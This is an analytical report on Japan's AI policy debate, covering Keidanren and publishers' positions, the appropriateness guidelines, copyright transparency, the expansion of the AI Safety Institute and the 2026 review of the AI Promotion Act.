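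### Keidanren on regulation

Keidanren had objected for years to rules it thought reached too far. In 2019 it warned that government guidelines on AI could deter companies from using the technology. Guidelines can do this even without penalties if a cautious legal department treats them as binding. In 2020 Keidanren objected that the European Commission, which was preparing AI legislation, defined AI too broadly. A broad definition could bring ordinary business software under rules meant for riskier systems.

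By 2023 Keidanren had a fuller position, which called for clarifying the separate responsibilities of developers, companies that build services on other firms' models, and users. It advised against relying on legislation alone and asked that voluntary efforts be respected, with room for soft law, norms and market pressure. Dividing responsibility makes sense because a developer cannot foresee every use of a model and a user cannot inspect how it was trained. But it can also leave an injured customer unsure whom to hold responsible. The plan does not resolve this problem, although the government asks five ministries and agencies to consider a framework for civil liability.

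Keidanren also wanted Japan's approach to be consistent with other countries'. In May 2025, it and the other G7 business federations issued the *B7 Summit 2025 Joint Recommendations*, whose chapter on "responsible AI" covers faster adoption and digital rules that are compatible across borders.

One of Keidanren's September 2025 requests for regulatory reform shows that it did not oppose every legal duty. Japanese law bars anyone but lawyers from handling legal matters for pay. Under Justice Ministry guidelines from August 2023, a service that automatically redrafts a contract based on the deal's history may break that law, so no company offers one. In *Promoting Legal-Tech Services That Use Generative AI* (2026), slides for a government working group, Keidanren asked the government to allow such services under conditions. The government could, for example, require companies to set up a system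 for judging the AI's output, or require that lawyers supervise the service's development.

If specialised services stay off the market, Keidanren expects more companies to end up with legally unsound contracts after relying on general-purpose chatbots, which are easy to get and give plausible answers even when they are wrong. This safety argument is fair, but the slides only estimate the time that companies would save. One unnamed company group, whose 20 legal staff spend 8,000 hours a year reviewing 4,000 contracts, expects to halve those hours. Keidanren gives no error rates for the specialised tools, so the government cannot tell whether those tools are safer than a chatbot.

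Miho Naganuma of NEC gave the expert panel the most detailed business view of safety measures. She had earlier represented Keidanren on the study group that prepared the AI Promotion Act. The Cabinet Office's *Joint Meeting of the AI Strategy Council and AI Legislation Study Group* (2025) lists her as head of a working group on international strategy in Keidanren's digital economy committee. She sat on the expert panel for NEC, so her remarks there are not Keidanren's official position, but they closely fit its earlier papers.

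At the November meeting, Naganuma supported a risk-based approach, in which riskier uses of AI face stricter requirements. She wanted the government to prefer technical safeguards to regulation where they can reduce a risk. She also wanted companies to get credit for voluntarily reporting their precautions, so that reporting would not only be about accidents and scandals. Preferring technical solutions is reasonable if someone independent can check that they work, because a company that tests its own safeguards and chooses what to publish has a reason to present them favorably.

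### The case for binding rules

The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association argued that Japan urgently needed new legislation because AI services were already harming its members. AI search tools answer questions directly, so users no longer visit the websites that the information came from. Publishers then lose the income that pays for further reporting, which the association said could impair the public's right to know. It had repeatedly asked AI companies to get permission before using news content, but few had signed contracts or paid. Some articles ended up in AI services even though the publisher had set up technical blocks.

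The association's objection to soft law is hard to answer. The Agency for Cultural Affairs had already published guidance on AI and copyright, and the association said that some companies, mainly foreign ones, ignored it. Another voluntary guideline would mostly affect companies that were already willing to comply. Voluntary measures work best when a company's mistakes hurt its own customers, who can then switch to a competitor. Publishers don't have that option, because a developer gains from their articles without needing them as customers.

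The association also called the outline's basic policies unbalanced because they dealt mostly with use and development. It asked the government to describe AI's risks in those policies and to add the protection of intellectual property. It also said the government should get permission and pay for content when building datasets, and should consider whether developers had cleared the rights to their data when buying AI from them.

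The association mainly wanted the guidelines to provide for more disclosure, so that rights holders could find out whether a developer had used their work. It also asked officials to delete wording that limited disclosure to what was "technically possible", because developers could use the opacity of AI systems as an excuse.

Many members of the public had similar concerns. The outline of the guidelines drew 352 comments, which AI minister Kimi Onoda told the panel in December were mainly about intellectual property and the spread of false information. The public also worried about deepfakes and fraud. Guidelines do little to stop fraudsters, who are already breaking the law, but they could have more effect on the companies that make the tools, for instance by persuading them to mark AI-generated images.

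Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, accepted the guidelines but doubted that publishing them would be enough. He wanted the government to monitor whether companies followed them and to link the guidelines to public procurement. He also wanted providers whose models greatly affect people's lives to get more specific guidance and report on their progress. These measures would answer part of the newspapers' objection, because the government would at least know which companies were ignoring the guidelines.

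### The replies from business and government

Business members of the panel thought the government had struck about the right balance between promoting innovation and dealing with risk. Yousuke Okada, the head of the AI company ABEJA, said the plan handled this trade-off very well. On copyright, he warned against excessive rules that would apply only to Japanese companies. Sony's Hiroaki Kitano saw a risk-averse attitude in the public comments and wanted officials to respond to it carefully, but also to concentrate more on growth and economic security.

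The warning about Japanese companies is reasonable, but it applies to voluntary guidance too. If Japanese companies follow the guidance out of caution while foreign ones ignore it, the Japanese companies are still at a disadvantage. A law would at least give the government something to enforce against foreign companies that do business in Japan, although enforcement abroad would be difficult.

Officials chose to start with soft law. The government's intellectual property secretariat told the panel it was important to publish guidelines first and win the public's understanding. Akiko Murakami, the head of AISI, agreed that stronger guidelines should come first, but wanted the government to consider changing the law at the same time. Atsushi Okada, a lawyer on the panel, preferred to keep the existing copyright law and discuss transparency further.

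### The guidelines and the copyright dispute

The appropriateness guidelines largely follow the business view. They set no single definition or absolute standard of appropriate AI. Each organisation chooses its own measures, taking into account the AI it works with, its purpose and its own role in society. The Japan Association of New Economy agreed with this voluntary approach when it commented on the draft, but asked officials to fill in footnotes that lacked specifics.

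A flexible standard suits a technology that hospitals and game studios use in very different ways, but it leaves unclear when a company has done enough. Naganuma expected arguments about this and asked the government to make clear what companies would gain by showing that they met the guidelines. She was pleased that the guidelines included elements of the reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, the international effort on AI governance that Japan started through the G7. A company that already reports under that framework should have less extra work in Japan, which is the benefit Keidanren wanted from consistency with other countries.

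The newspaper association got much less. In the adopted plan, the chapter on basic policies still does not mention intellectual property. The measures on Japanese-language data include no duty to get permission or pay, and those on government procurement include no copyright test. The government does promise to promote payments to content holders and to set up a consultation service on infringement by generative AI. The outline also mentioned drawing up guidelines on such payments, but the adopted plan leaves this out.

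By January 2026, however, the government had drafted a code on intellectual property and transparency in generative AI. Under its "comply or explain" method, a company either follows each principle or gives its reasons for not doing so. This is closer to what publishers wanted, because a company that discloses nothing would have to explain why.

The Japan Association of New Economy asked which article of the AI Promotion Act the code was based on and what would count as an adequate explanation. It also wanted listed companies to be allowed to use their existing investor reports instead of a new format. Publishers also have reason to care what counts as an adequate explanation, because if any explanation will do, a company can follow the code without telling them anything useful.

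The government promises research on deepfakes under Article 16 of the Act and support for watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content. It also plans to make the police better at dealing with fraud and cyberattacks that use AI. Atsushi Okada had noted that the government already had a timetable for dealing with sexual deepfakes of minors, and wanted it to tell the public what existing law could and could not do about other kinds. The plan does not commit the government to doing so.

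### AISI and the most capable models

The members who wanted more checking had their clearest success with AISI. The government promises to roughly double the institute's staff immediately. Its benchmark is the British institute, which has about 200 people, but the plan sets no date for reaching that number. Ikegai had asked for this kind of comparison in November, and Murakami had told the panel that her institute was not as well staffed as the British one.

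AISI is also to become the core of a system that tests models for security and "broader appropriateness" as well as safety. Ren Ito of Sakana AI supported a wider role for the institute but warned against giving it every task. Because few specialists are available, a long list of duties could leave them less time for the difficult work of testing models.

Companies had little reason to resist a stronger AISI. Its tests could help them show customers that a product is trustworthy, and developers could decline to submit a model. The tests would also independently check the technical safeguards that Naganuma prefers.

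Neither Keidanren nor the plan directly addresses severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with making biological weapons or AI that escapes human control. The government's list of risks includes errors, bias, crime, loss of privacy, disinformation and cyberattacks. It also includes "excessive dependence", which panel member Yuko Harayama asked officials to add in November, but not emotional manipulation, which she mentioned with it. Cyberattacks could be severe, but the plan has no separate measures for the models best able to carry them out. The plan also does not mention artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, although Murakami had told the panel that Japan should prepare for it in the longer term.

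Keidanren's 2023 strategy does not name such dangers in any of its headings on risk. Keidanren's annual report covers cyberattacks on infrastructure and companies, and calls for cooperation across industries and with the government and other countries. These are serious concerns for Keidanren's members, but they are not a policy on the most capable models.

Letting each organisation choose its own measures is a poor way to handle severe risks, because the people harmed may have no connection with the developer and a single careless company could cause the damage. AISI could examine such dangers as part of its general work on model risks, but only if developers gave it access.

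### The 2026 review of the AI Promotion Act

In July 2026 the government decided to review the Act so that it could evaluate high-performance AI, and the expert panel worked on amendments in October. In the first plan, the government had instead relied on the existing Act and a larger AISI.

Under the existing Act, evaluation depends on developers' goodwill. AISI's agreement with Anthropic shows that some will cooperate. But a developer rushing to release a model, or one that has found something worrying in its own tests, has a reason to refuse.

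Public interest had also grown. The draft of the second plan drew 8,774 comments in five days in June, all but 153 of them from individuals, compared with 603 for the first outline. Officials' list of the main opinions included the view that AI can now make and act on a series of decisions by itself, so the government should work out technical and institutional arrangements according to how closely humans are involved. The Japan Association of New Economy complained again that it had less than a week to comment.

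Keidanren's earlier positions do not rule out compulsory evaluation. Defining the models covered as only the most capable ones would avoid the problem Keidanren saw in the European definition in 2020. Most of its members would then have no new duties, though those that develop models would care where the government set the threshold.

Naganuma's warning about obligations unique to Japan would be stronger if Japan required tests that no other country did, and weaker if AISI accepted results from similar institutes abroad. Keidanren's request on contract software suggests that it can accept compulsory checks when they help companies use AI. Evaluations of the most capable models might also help companies do so, since few Keidanren members could test a foreign model for dangerous abilities themselves.
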